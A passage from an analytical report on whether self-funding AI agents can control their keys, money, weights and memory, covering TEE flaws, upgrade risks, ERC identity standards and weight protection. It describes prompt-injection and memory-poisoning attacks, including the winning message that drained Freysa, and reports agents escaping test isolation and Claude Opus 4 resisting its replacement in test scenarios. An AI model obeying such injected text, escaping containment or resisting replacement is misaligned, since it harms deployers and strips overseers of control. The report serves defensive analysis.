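BadFuse undermines a different safeguard, the one against outdated firmware. AMD designed its chips to sign attestations with a key that depends on the firmware version. Old, vulnerable firmware cannot derive a newer version's key, so an outsider can insist on an up-to-date machine. Shen and Qin recovered the secret from which all these keys are derived, which lets an operator run old firmware and attest to the newest. AMD correctly answered that the attack depends on an earlier exploit, which itself uses a publicly known flaw, but this doesn't help someone looking at a forged report. She would do better to refuse all attestations from that generation of chips.

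### When strangers own the machines

The makers' replies are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from Google. Guards and biometric locks keep most people away from the memory, and Google has a reputation to lose. An agent on decentralised compute may be running on a machine in somebody's garage, because many blockchain networks have let any machine join if it presented a valid quote, wherever it was. The owner of such a machine can work on it unobserved for as long as he wants. He can also look up the agent's balance on the public ledger to see whether it would cover the cost of the attack equipment, which he can reuse on other agents.

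An attestation quote contains no evidence of where the chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone could run it in a basement and get a quote that looks as if it came from a Google data centre.

If an agent hires ten strangers to run the same program, one honest operator is enough to expose tampering, because that operator's output will differ from the others'. But if all ten hold the private key, the agent can lose control of it through any one of them. Splitting the key among them fixes this but makes signing slower and adds network traffic.

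After the 2025 attacks, the networks that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to. The Ritual developer found none that promised to stay open to anyone with a valid quote. Intel has proposed a scheme in which a machine's owner signs a statement that it controls the hardware, and a group called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm where machines are. Both make the arrangement depend on a person or company, which it was meant to avoid. A reader of the post asked whether its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The developer replied that those companies do provide physical custody today, but conceded that a government could still compel them to cooperate. An agent must therefore choose between an unknown host that might steal from it and a company that has to obey court orders.

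### Changing the program

Someone who can upgrade an agent's program can gain control of its keys and money without attacking the chip. In dstack, an approved new version inherits the old version's keys, so an outsider who checks the chip and the code learns nothing about versions the developer approves later. The quote from that check remains accurate for the old version, but it doesn't protect the money from a new one.

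A thief who steals the developer's key for approving upgrades can also empty the agent's wallet without breaking into the server, and that key may well be on an ordinary laptop. Requiring several signers makes the theft harder. A compulsory delay before each upgrade would give outsiders time to read the new code, and might let the agent move its money first if its program could recognise a hostile upgrade.

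Somebody can also change code outside the agent's own program. On Google's cloud, customers can check that the firmware is the one Google intended, but Google does not publish the source code or a way to rebuild it. The Ritual developer adds that the host supplies configuration tables which can carry executable code, and that Google publishes no signed reference values for them. He concludes that Google could put a back door into any of these virtual machines. There is no evidence that it has done so, but its power to change this code does not appear in any smart contract.

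Most agents do not run in a TEE, so their operators can edit the program or replace its output. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments. Outsiders can also take over an operator's controls. In March 2025, a hacker broke into the dashboard of aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and queued instructions that made it send about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. Its maintainer said that nobody had tricked the model itself.

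*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Ethereum upgrade that lets an ordinary account with a private key take on the code of a smart contract. This makes it easier to put spending limits on an agent's account. But the paper also cites a security analysis which found that combining this feature with the main existing standard for smart wallets allows attacks that neither allows alone.

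### Persuading the agent to sign

A language model receives its deployer's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. If those instructions are to send the attacker money, the theft looks like any other payment, with a valid signature from the right program on a genuine chip. A notary's proof that the model made the decision would also be valid.

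People could try to persuade Freysa, an agent that went live on 22 November 2024, to give away the money it held, which its instructions forbade. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and most of each fee was added to that money. The developer Jarrod Watts recounted the contest on X. The fee rose from about $10 to around $450, and the first 481 messages failed. The 482nd won 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000. Its writer told Freysa that it was in a new session and that its function for approving transfers was meant for *incoming* money, then offered to contribute $100. Freysa called the function to accept the contribution, which sent him all the money it held.

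Only one of 482 attempts to make Freysa break its single rule succeeded, but that one took everything it had. The rising fee for messages also protected Freysa in a way that most agents can't copy, since an agent that answers the public on X has to read messages that cost nothing to send.

Freysa's attacker had to succeed within one message, but an attacker who can write to an agent's memory can plant text that takes effect later. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested this on ElizaOS, a popular framework for building cryptocurrency agents. They got the agent to store a false record of earlier events that directed transfers to the attacker's address. When somebody later asked for an ordinary transfer, the agent read the record and sent the money to the attacker. The victim could have been using a different platform from the one where the attacker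 planted the record.

Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attack cases. Planted memories worked significantly more often than instructions injected into the current prompt. Defences designed for prompt injection gave limited protection once the stored records were corrupt, which makes sense if the model treats those records as established facts. Further training made the attacks succeed much less often while preserving the model's performance on single-step tasks. Agents that manage money often have to plan over many steps, so it is less clear whether they would perform as well after that training.

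Ordinary assistants have had the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes how a malicious document could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made the Mac app send the user's later conversations to the attacker. It also describes an attack in which text hidden in a code file got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret credentials from a configuration file and leak them. If an agent keeps its private key in a file that its tools can read, an attacker may be able to persuade it to hand over the key and then spend its money at any time.

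### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should stop relying on the model to resist attacks. Better training can substantially reduce successful attacks, but determined attackers have kept succeeding, as they did with image-recognition models years earlier. The paper proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The model can request any action, but a separate, simpler component called a reference monitor checks each request against a written policy before anything happens. A model manipulated by an attacker can then do no more harm than the policy allows.

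It proposes three defences, and each restricts what the agent can do.

- **Separating instructions from data.** The model would obey its deployer and treat everything else as information. Nobody knows how to guarantee this in a language model. A strict version would also stop an agent from following the instructions for a service it had just discovered, which is much of the reason for having an agent.
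- **Least privilege.** The agent gets only the permissions its current task requires. A payment policy might list approved recipients and a maximum amount. Somebody has to write that policy, and translating a request in plain English into exact rules, with proof that the rules match it, is still an open problem.
- **Information-flow control.** The system labels data by source and restricts where it can go. When a model reads several sources together, its output has to carry all of their labels, and soon everything carries every label. If the rule is that no untrusted text may influence a payment, an agent that has read one web page can no longer pay anybody.

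The paper suggests exceptions, such as asking a person to approve a particular payment. This is sensible for a company's purchasing agent, but a serious concession for an agent that is supposed to have no human sponsor.

A wallet is unusually well suited to a reference monitor, because every payment on a blockchain is a transaction, and a smart contract that holds the money can check each one. If Freysa's designers had used a contract that refused every outgoing payment, no message could have released the money, but there would have been no contest either. A contract can check the address and amount of a payment, but not whether the address belongs to a real hosting company or whether the company ever supplied the server.

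Suppose a self-funding agent finds a cheaper host and wants to move. The contract that controls its money blocks the payment if the new host isn't on the approved list. If the agent can add hosts to the list, so can anyone who persuades the agent. If a person adds them, the agent needs that person's permission to survive. A list that nobody can change avoids both problems, but the agent can't pay for hosting once the last approved host closes down. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the agent would still face the same three options.

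One objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any restrictions. The paper discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents misused a shared service for downloading software, which could make internet requests on their behalf. The paper attributes the escape to a failure to apply the principles fully, since one route was left unguarded. That seems right, but one could say the same after any escape, so it provides little reassurance about the next one. A payment contract is more likely to withstand a capable agent than a whole computer is, because it is small enough for people to check thoroughly and has far fewer routes around it.

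### No bank and no court

A bank can cancel a stolen card and often reverse the thief's payment, but nobody has an ordinary way to reverse a blockchain payment once it is final. Ethereum's users once undid a major theft, from the 2016 venture capital fund, by agreeing to run new software that moved the money back. That theft involved a large share of all the ether in existence, and reversing it took a public campaign and split the network in two, so an agent that has lost $47,000 can't expect the same remedy.

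A court can still order a thief to return the money, but somebody has to identify the thief and bring the claim. A deployer who lost money through an agent can go to the police, hire investigators, or ask an exchange to freeze the thief's account. If the agent has no human sponsor, there may be nobody with a reason to do any of this. The stolen money may also have been all the agent had to pay for a lawyer or for the computing that keeps it running.

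So the protection has to come before the payment. For example, the contract could hold large payments for a day to leave time to cancel a bad one. If a person can cancel payments, the agent no longer has sole control of its money. A second language model could do this job instead, but an attacker who fooled the agent with one message can write another for the second model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that defeat a model and its guard together.

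## Can an agent control its own weights?

Control of an asset includes the power to keep others from using it, which is the difficult part with weights because they can be copied. Unlike a theft of money, copying an agent's weights leaves the original file in place, and the agent runs exactly as before.

Blockchains prevent people from spending the same coin twice. If Bob has 1 ETH and signs it over to both Alice and Carol, the computers that keep the ledger accept one payment and reject the other, because they all check the same record of his balance. Running a model involves no such check, so a second computer with a copy of the weights file can run the same model. A ledger could list the file's hash beside an agent's address, but that would not stop anyone with a copy from running the model.

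An agent can have exclusive control of its weights only while they stay secret, and it cannot undo a leak. If it suspects that someone has copied its private key, it can send its money to a new address, but it has no similar way to secure leaked weights. Even if it trained further, the thief would keep a working copy of the stolen version.

Most agents call a hosted model, so the provider holds the weights and the agent has none to keep secret. The provider can retire the model, and a government can also intervene. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026. An agent built on Fable 5 would have kept the coins in its wallet but needed another model to decide how to spend them.

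An agent that runs on an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, has no exclusive control of its weights, because anyone can download them. But it is harder to cut off, since no company can recall the copies and the agent can download another if its host shuts down. Open weights may therefore be better for an agent that only aims to keep running. Exclusive control matters more if the agent sells access to its weights, or if a copy could pass for the original. An agent that needs exclusive control would most naturally use weights that nobody has published, such as an open model trained further on the agent's own records.

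### Encrypting the file

Encryption can keep such a file secret even when the agent runs on a stranger's machine. The model needs a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of its arithmetic, with a protected mode like that of a trusted execution environment (TEE). The procedure has five steps:

1. Whoever has the weights encrypts the file. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 140 GB, and the encrypted version is about the same size. It can sit on any disk, because it is useless without the decryption key.
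2. The agent rents a machine whose processor and GPU both support confidential computing.
3. The processor issues a quote for the software it is running, and the GPU issues a report of its own.
4. A key service, such as dstack's network, checks both documents and sends the decryption key into the protected virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU over an encrypted link.

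Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode together protect the weights in the processor, on the link between the processor and the GPU, in the GPU's memory and on the connections between GPUs. They tested Nvidia's B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 140 GB model fits on one chip with 43 GB to spare. The encrypted link carries about 10 GB a second, so loading the model would take around 14 seconds.

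Once the model is loaded, the protection reduces performance only slightly if the software suits it. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a somewhat larger reduction on the older H100.

| Hardware and task | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, patched software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
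| One B200, software as shipped, in a poorly suited mode | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |

The wide range comes mostly from how the processor sends commands to the GPU. Each command crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sends about 181 commands for each step of text generation. Protection lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program bundled all the commands into one, protection lengthened the step only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

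Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting a small performance penalty. They also assumed the hardware was secure and measured only that penalty. But the general pattern doesn't depend on their work. Chrapek and Copik, at ETH Zurich, found that the penalty shrinks as the GPU handles more and longer requests at once, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same for the H200. This favours a company with thousands of customers over an agent that runs a private model for itself, one request at a time. A small agent might do without a GPU, since Chrapek and Copik found that protected CPUs can be cheaper or more secure for some work.

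The machines are also available to rent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents protected virtual machines with H100s. So neither speed nor supply prevents an agent from having sole control of its weights.

A more serious problem is that somebody had the weights before step 1. If a developer trained them on an ordinary server, nobody can verify a promise to delete the original. The developer can avoid this by starting from a public model and doing the private training inside protected machines, so that the new weights never exist in readable form anywhere else. The 10–13% training overhead seems tolerable. An outsider could then read the training program to check whether it exports the weights.

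Hu and Rong claim that when an agent keeps its keys and weights in a TEE, neither cloud administrators nor machine operators can inspect or tamper with it. That claim is too strong given the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Such attacks are worse for weights than for money, because an operator who reads the weights once can keep them for good. A thief can sometimes copy a model without the weights file, by querying it and training another model on its answers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who copied translation systems this way, and others who extracted one layer of a commercial language model through a limited number of queries.

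Encryption also adds a new way to lose the weights. If the decryption key is lost, the 140 GB file can't be read, and neither can any backup encrypted with the same key. Keeping spare copies of the key reduces this risk, but each one is another way for the weights to leak. Anyone who mainly wants the weights to survive would do better to spread unencrypted copies widely, but that rules out exclusive control. Dstack's network is a compromise, because the weights can survive the loss of the machine, but whoever approves upgrades can still get access to them.

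### Weights computed from the private key

Keisuke Suzuki of Hokkaido University has built an agent with no weights file to encrypt. As Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes, a small neural network's weights come directly from the agent's private key:

$$W = \text{HKDF}(sk,\ \text{tag})$$

Here $sk$ is the 32-byte private key, the tag is a fixed public label, and HKDF is the one-way function that dstack uses to derive its keys. HKDF expands the private key into 1,664 bytes, which the program reads as 416 weights between −0.25 and 0.25. The weights look random, but the same key always produces the same weights, so the program recomputes them when needed and never saves them.

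The network takes five numbers in and gives five out. Between steps it keeps a state $h$ of 16 numbers:

$$h_t = \text{hardtanh}(W_{xh}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = W_{hy}h_t$$

The input is $x_t$, the output is $y_t$, and hardtanh limits values to between −1 and 1. The three matrices have 80, 256 and 80 weights, for a total of 416.

The agent's host registers it on Solana's devnet, a public test network whose coins have no value, by posting the public key, a hash of the weights, a hash of the private key, and a zero-knowledge proof that all three came from the same private key. The network never receives the private key or the weights.

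At every later step, the host posts another proof that the weights have the stated hash, that the starting state is the last one recorded, and that the new state follows from the equations. A program on the blockchain verifies the proof, compares the hash with the registered one, and checks a signature made with the private key. If any check fails, it rejects the step. The host already proved at registration that the weights derive from the key, so later proofs rely on the matching hash instead of repeating the derivation.

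The longest timed run lasted 2.36 days and 166 steps, about one every 20 minutes. The host's software restarted twice, once after a network outage, and resumed from the state on the blockchain. The blockchain network rejected none of the steps. In a separate timing test, each proof took about 39 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Each proof covers only 416 multiplications, and Suzuki says that for a neural network this small, it would take less work to publish the weights and let everyone repeat the calculation. But the proofs keep the weights private, and checking them would take no more work for a larger neural network.

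Suzuki also tested whether the system could be cheated, using scripts that swapped in other weights, replayed an old proof and signed with the wrong key. The blockchain program rejected each attempt. Suzuki held all the keys during these tests, so they show that the software performs its checks, but protection against outsiders depends on the cryptography. Two agents with different keys behaved differently, with an average distance of 0.68 between their states, compared with zero for two agents with the same key.

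In a later version, each step also takes a small fee from an account that only the blockchain program can debit. Over 168 steps, the balance fell from 12,000,000 to 10,320,000 of Solana's smallest units. In a separate test, the program stopped once an agent's balance fell below 10,000,000. Suzuki supplied the starting balance, and the agent earned nothing.

The design is good at exposing substituted weights. Even an operator who has the private key cannot run different weights under the agent's registered identity. But the agent does not control its weights, because the private key is stored unencrypted on one host. Suzuki concedes that the operator can halt the agent by no longer submitting steps, or seize it by copying the key. Anyone who copies the 32-byte key gets both the agent's signature and its weights, and the protocol cannot move the agent to a new key afterwards. Suzuki suggests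 keeping the key in a TEE or dividing it among several machines, but has built neither.

The weights are also useless for most purposes because they are untrained, frozen pseudorandom values. Ordinary training would change them, so they would no longer match the registered hash. An extension lets the agent switch to a new set derived from the key and a counter, but that set is just as random, and Suzuki says the switch is not learning.

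Trained weights cannot come from a key alone, because a key contains too little information. A 32-byte key has 256 bits, so there are at most $2^{256}$ keys, and no more sets of weights than that. Each of Suzuki's 416 weights uses 15 bits, which allows $2^{6240}$ settings. The chance that any key at all produces one particular setting is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^{256}}{2^{6240}} = 2^{-5984}$$

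Many settings might do the same job, so with a network this small somebody could try keys until one happened to work. Nobody will find a working language model that way. The information missing from the key has to come from somewhere else, and if it comes from a public file that the key unlocks, the result is ordinary encryption, and all 140 GB still have to be stored.

Suzuki's step-by-step check could in principle apply to trained weights, since any file has a hash. But a 70-billion-parameter model has about 168 million times as many weights as Suzuki's model, and Suzuki expects the computation needed for a proof to grow roughly in proportion once arithmetic accounts for most of it. A quote from a TEE can include the hash of a weights file and takes far less computation to produce, but anyone relying on it has to trust the chip.

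### A model that no machine holds whole

Splitting a private key among many computers keeps any one of them from using it alone, and Pluralis Research wants to do something similar with weights. In its approach, called protocol learning, many participants train and serve a large model together over the internet. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. The code and training data can be public, but no participant ever has all the weights. Pluralis wants to keep the weights split so that contributors can charge for the model, which they could not do if each of them could take a full copy.

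Splitting a model into fixed blocks of layers would not prevent theft, because a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every block, then combine them. Long and colleagues prevent this by repeatedly changing the blocks so that pieces from different times do not fit together.

Suppose one machine multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. They agree on a random number, say 2. The first doubles its multiplier to 12, the second halves its own to 2.5, and the product is still 30. Someone who copied the 6 yesterday and the 2.5 today gets 15. In a real model the multipliers are matrices, and the machines use a random invertible matrix $T$:

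$$V U = (VT)(T^{-1}U)$$

$V$ is the last matrix of one block and $U$ is the first matrix of the next. Both machines merge $T$ into their weights and then delete it. A thief with pieces from different times would have to guess the combined effect of every change in between. A thief who took part in one of those changes might know it, so newcomers must wait two rounds before they receive a block.

On a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. After 10,000 changes, or about three and a half days of service at that rate, the model performed as well as before, as long as the machines kept a high-precision copy of their weights on disk.

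Long and colleagues then simulated a theft. A model assembled from mismatched blocks performed as badly as one with random weights, and retraining it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. That is a strong deterrent to stealing a large model but a weak one for a small model, which a thief may be able to afford to retrain. A thief could instead try to send the same input through the model at two different times and calculate the missing matrix from the results, which would take almost no computing. Long and colleagues argue that this attack is impractical and easy to block.

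Security depends on most participants being honest, since machines that together hold every block at the same moment can assemble the model. All the experiments simulated the network on one computer, so real delays could be worse. Petals, an earlier system that spreads models over volunteers' machines without this protection, reaches about 6 tokens (word fragments) a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. The method also protects only weights that were never public, so it can't protect Llama, a test case that anyone can still download.

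An agent running on such a model would not hold its weights either. It would be a customer, using its own key to pay for access on the protocol's terms. This is safer than a hosted model in one respect, because no single company could withdraw the model. Long and colleagues worry about the same property, writing that nobody could inspect or disable the weights and that people could host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together.

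### Recognising a copy

*OML* (2024), from the open-source AI group Sentient, assumes that people will have the model file and proposes a way to catch those who misuse it. Its method is to train the model to give particular answers to a secret list of questions, and these question-and-answer pairs are the model's fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to report every use. Inspectors then send secret questions to public services. If a service gives the fingerprint answer and has no record of permission for that use, its host has broken the licence and loses the deposit.

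*OML* calls this "next-day security" because it detects a violation after the fact. An agent could use fingerprints to discover that someone was selling access to a copy of its weights, but it could not stop the copy from running, and it would never learn of a copy run in private. A thief who signed no licence has no deposit to lose, so the agent would need another way to make him stop. He could also try to train the fingerprints out. *OML* reports that they survive typical serving conditions, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attempt to remove them.

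Each inspection also shows the host one of the secret questions. Suzuki describes a related scheme, ZKROWNN, that uses a secret watermark in the weights to prove in zero knowledge whose they are. Its inventors call this proof of ownership, but as this report uses the term, it is evidence of where a model came from. Any legal right to the weights is a matter of intellectual property.

### When the developer keeps the file

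Losing the weights is a different danger from losing exclusive use of them, and a developer can guard against losing the weights without special cryptography. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

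Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with running the model for the public. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, so it normally takes retired models offline but keeps their weights (The Decoder, *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*).

Anthropic made the promise partly because users and researchers value particular models, and partly because the models might have morally relevant preferences, although the company calls this the most speculative reason. Another reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent it. A model might have less reason to resist replacement if it will be stored instead of deleted.

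Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses about its retirement were generally neutral. They included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model, and the company acted on both.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and developers can apply for access. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, although its *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

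Some critics think preservation is not enough. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects that many models, especially older Claude models, appear strongly averse to being retired. Anthropic warns that the answers in its retirement interviews can depend on context, including how much the model trusts the company. The same caution applies to interviews conducted by others.

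Even if a model wants to continue, the arrangement gives it no control, because Anthropic holds the weights and decides when to run them. The commitment includes no outside enforcer and does not cover what happens to the files if the company closes. The arrangement protects the weights well against a lost key or a broken machine, but not against Anthropic. Encrypted weights in a TEE are meant to be safe from the company too, but losing a single key could make them unrecoverable.

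In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it would like to go on sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and Anthropic offered it a weekly newsletter. Anthropic staff review each essay, can veto it, and post it by hand.

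## Can an agent keep its memory and identity when it is moved or copied?

Thousands of agents can call the same hosted model, so an agent differs from the others mostly in its stored memory. If a shop's agent moves to a new machine without that memory, it will write as well as before but will have no record of which customers it promised a refund.

### Storing memory under a key

Suppose an agent runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and keeps its notes in one file. It could save and reload the file in four steps:

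1. The program encrypts the file inside the TEE.
2. It uploads the encrypted file to several hosts on a distributed storage network such as IPFS, which finds files by their hash.
3. It records the hash on a blockchain, using the agent's private key to sign the transaction.
4. After a restart or a move, the program gets the decryption key from an attestation-checking service such as dstack's. It then downloads the file, compares it with the recorded hash and decrypts it.

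| Step | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Secrecy from the storage hosts | Hosts can delete the file; anyone who gets the decryption key can read it |
| Distributed storage | Availability, while at least one host keeps the file | All the hosts may stop storing it |
| Hash on a blockchain | Integrity, since any change to the file changes the hash | A hash cannot rebuild a missing file |
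| Decryption only in an attested program | Secrecy from the machine's operator | Flaws in the chip or program, and anything the program sends out |

The last row matters most for an agent with a hosted model. To use its notes, the program copies the relevant ones into the model's input, so the model's provider can read them. Keeping them from everyone would require running the model on protected hardware as well. If the decryption key leaks, switching to a new one protects only later versions of the file, because anyone could have saved the earlier versions from a public network.

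Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, suggest keeping agents' long-term memory on storage networks, which they say ensure both integrity and availability. They are right about integrity, but availability depends on somebody continuing to store the file. Storing more copies helps. If each host has a 10% chance of dropping the file in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that five hosts all drop it that year is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. But hosts may well leave for a shared reason, such as a fall in the price of the coin they are paid in or the agent running out of money. A network can make hosts forfeit a deposit if they lose a file, which discourages deletion but doesn't bring the memory back.

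A matching hash is also no evidence that the notes are true, because a false memory that an attacker planted will pass the check like any other.

The recorded hash does help against an operator who restarts the agent from an old copy of its memory, because the program can look up the latest hash and reject a file that doesn't match. But the operator also controls the agent's internet connection and might show it an equally old copy of the ledger. The program could guard against this by checking the ledger on several independent servers. Alternatively, the contract that holds the agent's money could refuse any transaction that doesn't build on the latest recorded memory, much as Suzuki's blockchain program does with its agent's steps. This would stop a rolled-back agent from paying people, though not from making promises to them.

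The agent can still lose anything it has learned since its last record, because the operator can cut the power before it saves. Recording more often reduces the potential loss but costs more. Manipulating an agent's public rating takes one short record, at a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). If recording a memory hash costs about the same, doing so every hour for a year would cost around $480 on Ethereum or $24 on Base.

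### ERC-8004: an entry in a registry

Outsiders need a way to tell that the agent on the new machine is the one they dealt with before. Ethereum developers have proposed several standards for this, known as ERCs (Ethereum Requests for Comments). Most now use a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique entry in a smart contract that records which address holds it. The proposals call the holder the "owner", though the token gives only control.

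*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries, one each for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work. In this first version, each agent had a blockchain address, and only a transaction from that address could change the agent's entry or replace the address. Whoever could use the agent's key therefore controlled its identity.

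That changed when the entry became an NFT. Under the later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, whoever holds the token can transfer the agent or let others manage it. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses, which the holder can change. The agent's own key may give it no control over any of this. In the deployed version, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, the agent's payment wallet starts out as the holder's address. Changing it requires a signature from the new wallet, and transferring the token clears it. So a deployer can keep the token under one key and give the agent another for daily payments. Alchemy, which sells tools to blockchain developers, recommends this kind of separation, which is safer for the deployer. The deployer can also sell the agent's identity without the agent's signature.

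The text has no procedure for recovering a lost key. According to RNWY, a website about agent identity, the reference registries are upgradeable, so whoever controls the upgrades might be able to change the rules.

ERC-8004 reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. In an updated version of their study, Shen and colleagues count 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September. Few of these seem to be working agents. Xiong and colleagues examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May and found a valid registration file listing at least one service for 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 53% had no file. Platforms also register agents in bulk. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 tokens on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses.

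An agent's ratings stay with its token, so it can keep its reputation when its machine, model or key changes. For the same reason, a fraudster can acquire a good reputation by buying the token. These reputations may be worth little at present. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base for coordinated behaviour of the kind one person produces with many addresses. They also calculated that a single rating of about −155,000, which the contract would accept, would reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 existing ratings. The registry for independent checks could provide better evidence, but the researchers found no working version of it on the main networks.

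### ERC-7857: a token with the agent's data

An ERC-8004 token only points to a description of an agent. Ethereum's *ERC-7857* is for selling the agent itself, including its model, memory and character. The blockchain stores hashes of the encrypted data, and the data itself is kept elsewhere.

Suppose Dana sells an agent to Eli. A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the agent's data, re-encrypts it with a new key, and encrypts that key so that only Eli can decrypt it. Eli signs a statement that the re-encrypted file is available in storage. The contract checks the evidence, makes Eli the holder, replaces the old hashes and publishes the encrypted key.

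Eli's signature is the only evidence that the file is available, and it shows only that the file was available when he signed. The hosts could delete it the next day. Eli also can't be sure that he has the only copy. 0G, a company that promotes the standard, says in its documentation that a buyer gets full access to the agent's data. Dana presumably had the same access, so she could have saved everything and may still be running the agent. Re-encrypting the data protects what Eli adds later, as long as Dana doesn't know the new key. She would know it if the parties used a zero-knowledge proof instead of a TEE, and Eli would then have to change the key before his next update. The reference code doesn't yet accept zero-knowledge proofs.

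That code also includes an ordinary transfer function that moves the token without re-encrypting the data, which could leave a buyer with a token for a file he cannot open. The holder can replace the recorded hashes at any time without proving how the new data relates to the old. An administrator can pause the verification that a full transfer needs, or replace the program that does it. If the holder loses his key, the code has no way to recover the token.

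The proposal also has a clone function, which creates a second token with the same data and leaves the first one in place. Two people can then each hold a properly registered token for what was one agent.

### ERC-8181: a token that holds itself

Dana and Eli treat the agent as property. In *ERC-8181*, Cyan and Ruderman (2026) want agents to be "autonomous entities rather than property". They build on an earlier standard, ERC-6551, which gives a token its own account and lets whoever holds the token control that account. They move the token into the account it controls, so no person holds either.

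Somebody still has to sign for the agent, so the contract keeps a list of "executors", which are keys or contracts that can act on its behalf. *The Agent That Owns Itself* (Antoine, 2026), a post for a company that makes blockchain-viewing software, lists six permissions an executor can have: making calls to other contracts, running another contract's code as its own, recording memory, managing executors, transferring assets, and submitting signs of life. The deployer has to appoint an executor before moving the token into the account; otherwise, nobody can ever operate the agent.

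The permission to manage executors matters most, because whoever has it can presumably appoint others and remove rivals. Antoine suggests checking whether a person has ever had it. That is a good test, but it can't distinguish an address whose key is in a TEE from one whose key is held by the deployer. Cyan and Ruderman recommend a TEE but don't require it, and they would label an agent without one "trust-dependent".

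An executor with permission to record memory can post a hash of the agent's current memory, with a link to the file. It can also record a piece of work along with the state of the memory that produced it. These records could help an investigator establish what was in the agent's memory when it wrote something, if somebody still has the file.

The deployer also names a recovery nominee, who can take over if the agent submits no sign of life for a set time. Antoine presents this as the answer to an agent that "goes rogue" and wastes its money. It seems poorly suited to that, since such an agent can keep submitting signs of life. It works better against an agent that is behaving well, because a nominee who also runs the machine can switch the agent off, wait for the time to pass and take control.

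| | ERC-8004 | ERC-7857 | ERC-8181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the blockchain records | A link to a registration file, and ratings | Hashes of the encrypted data, and locked keys | Hashes of memory and work, permissions, signs of life |
| Who can transfer the agent | The token's holder, or someone the holder approves | The token's holder, or someone the holder approves | No outside holder; executors with enough permissions |
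| Who can recover it after losing the key | Nobody, under the standard | Nobody, in the reference code | The nominee, after a period of silence |
| Status | In use since January 2026 | Published proposal with reference code | Draft under review in March 2026 |
| Measured use | 530,266 registrations, few of them working agents | No comparable count | A demonstration on a test network |

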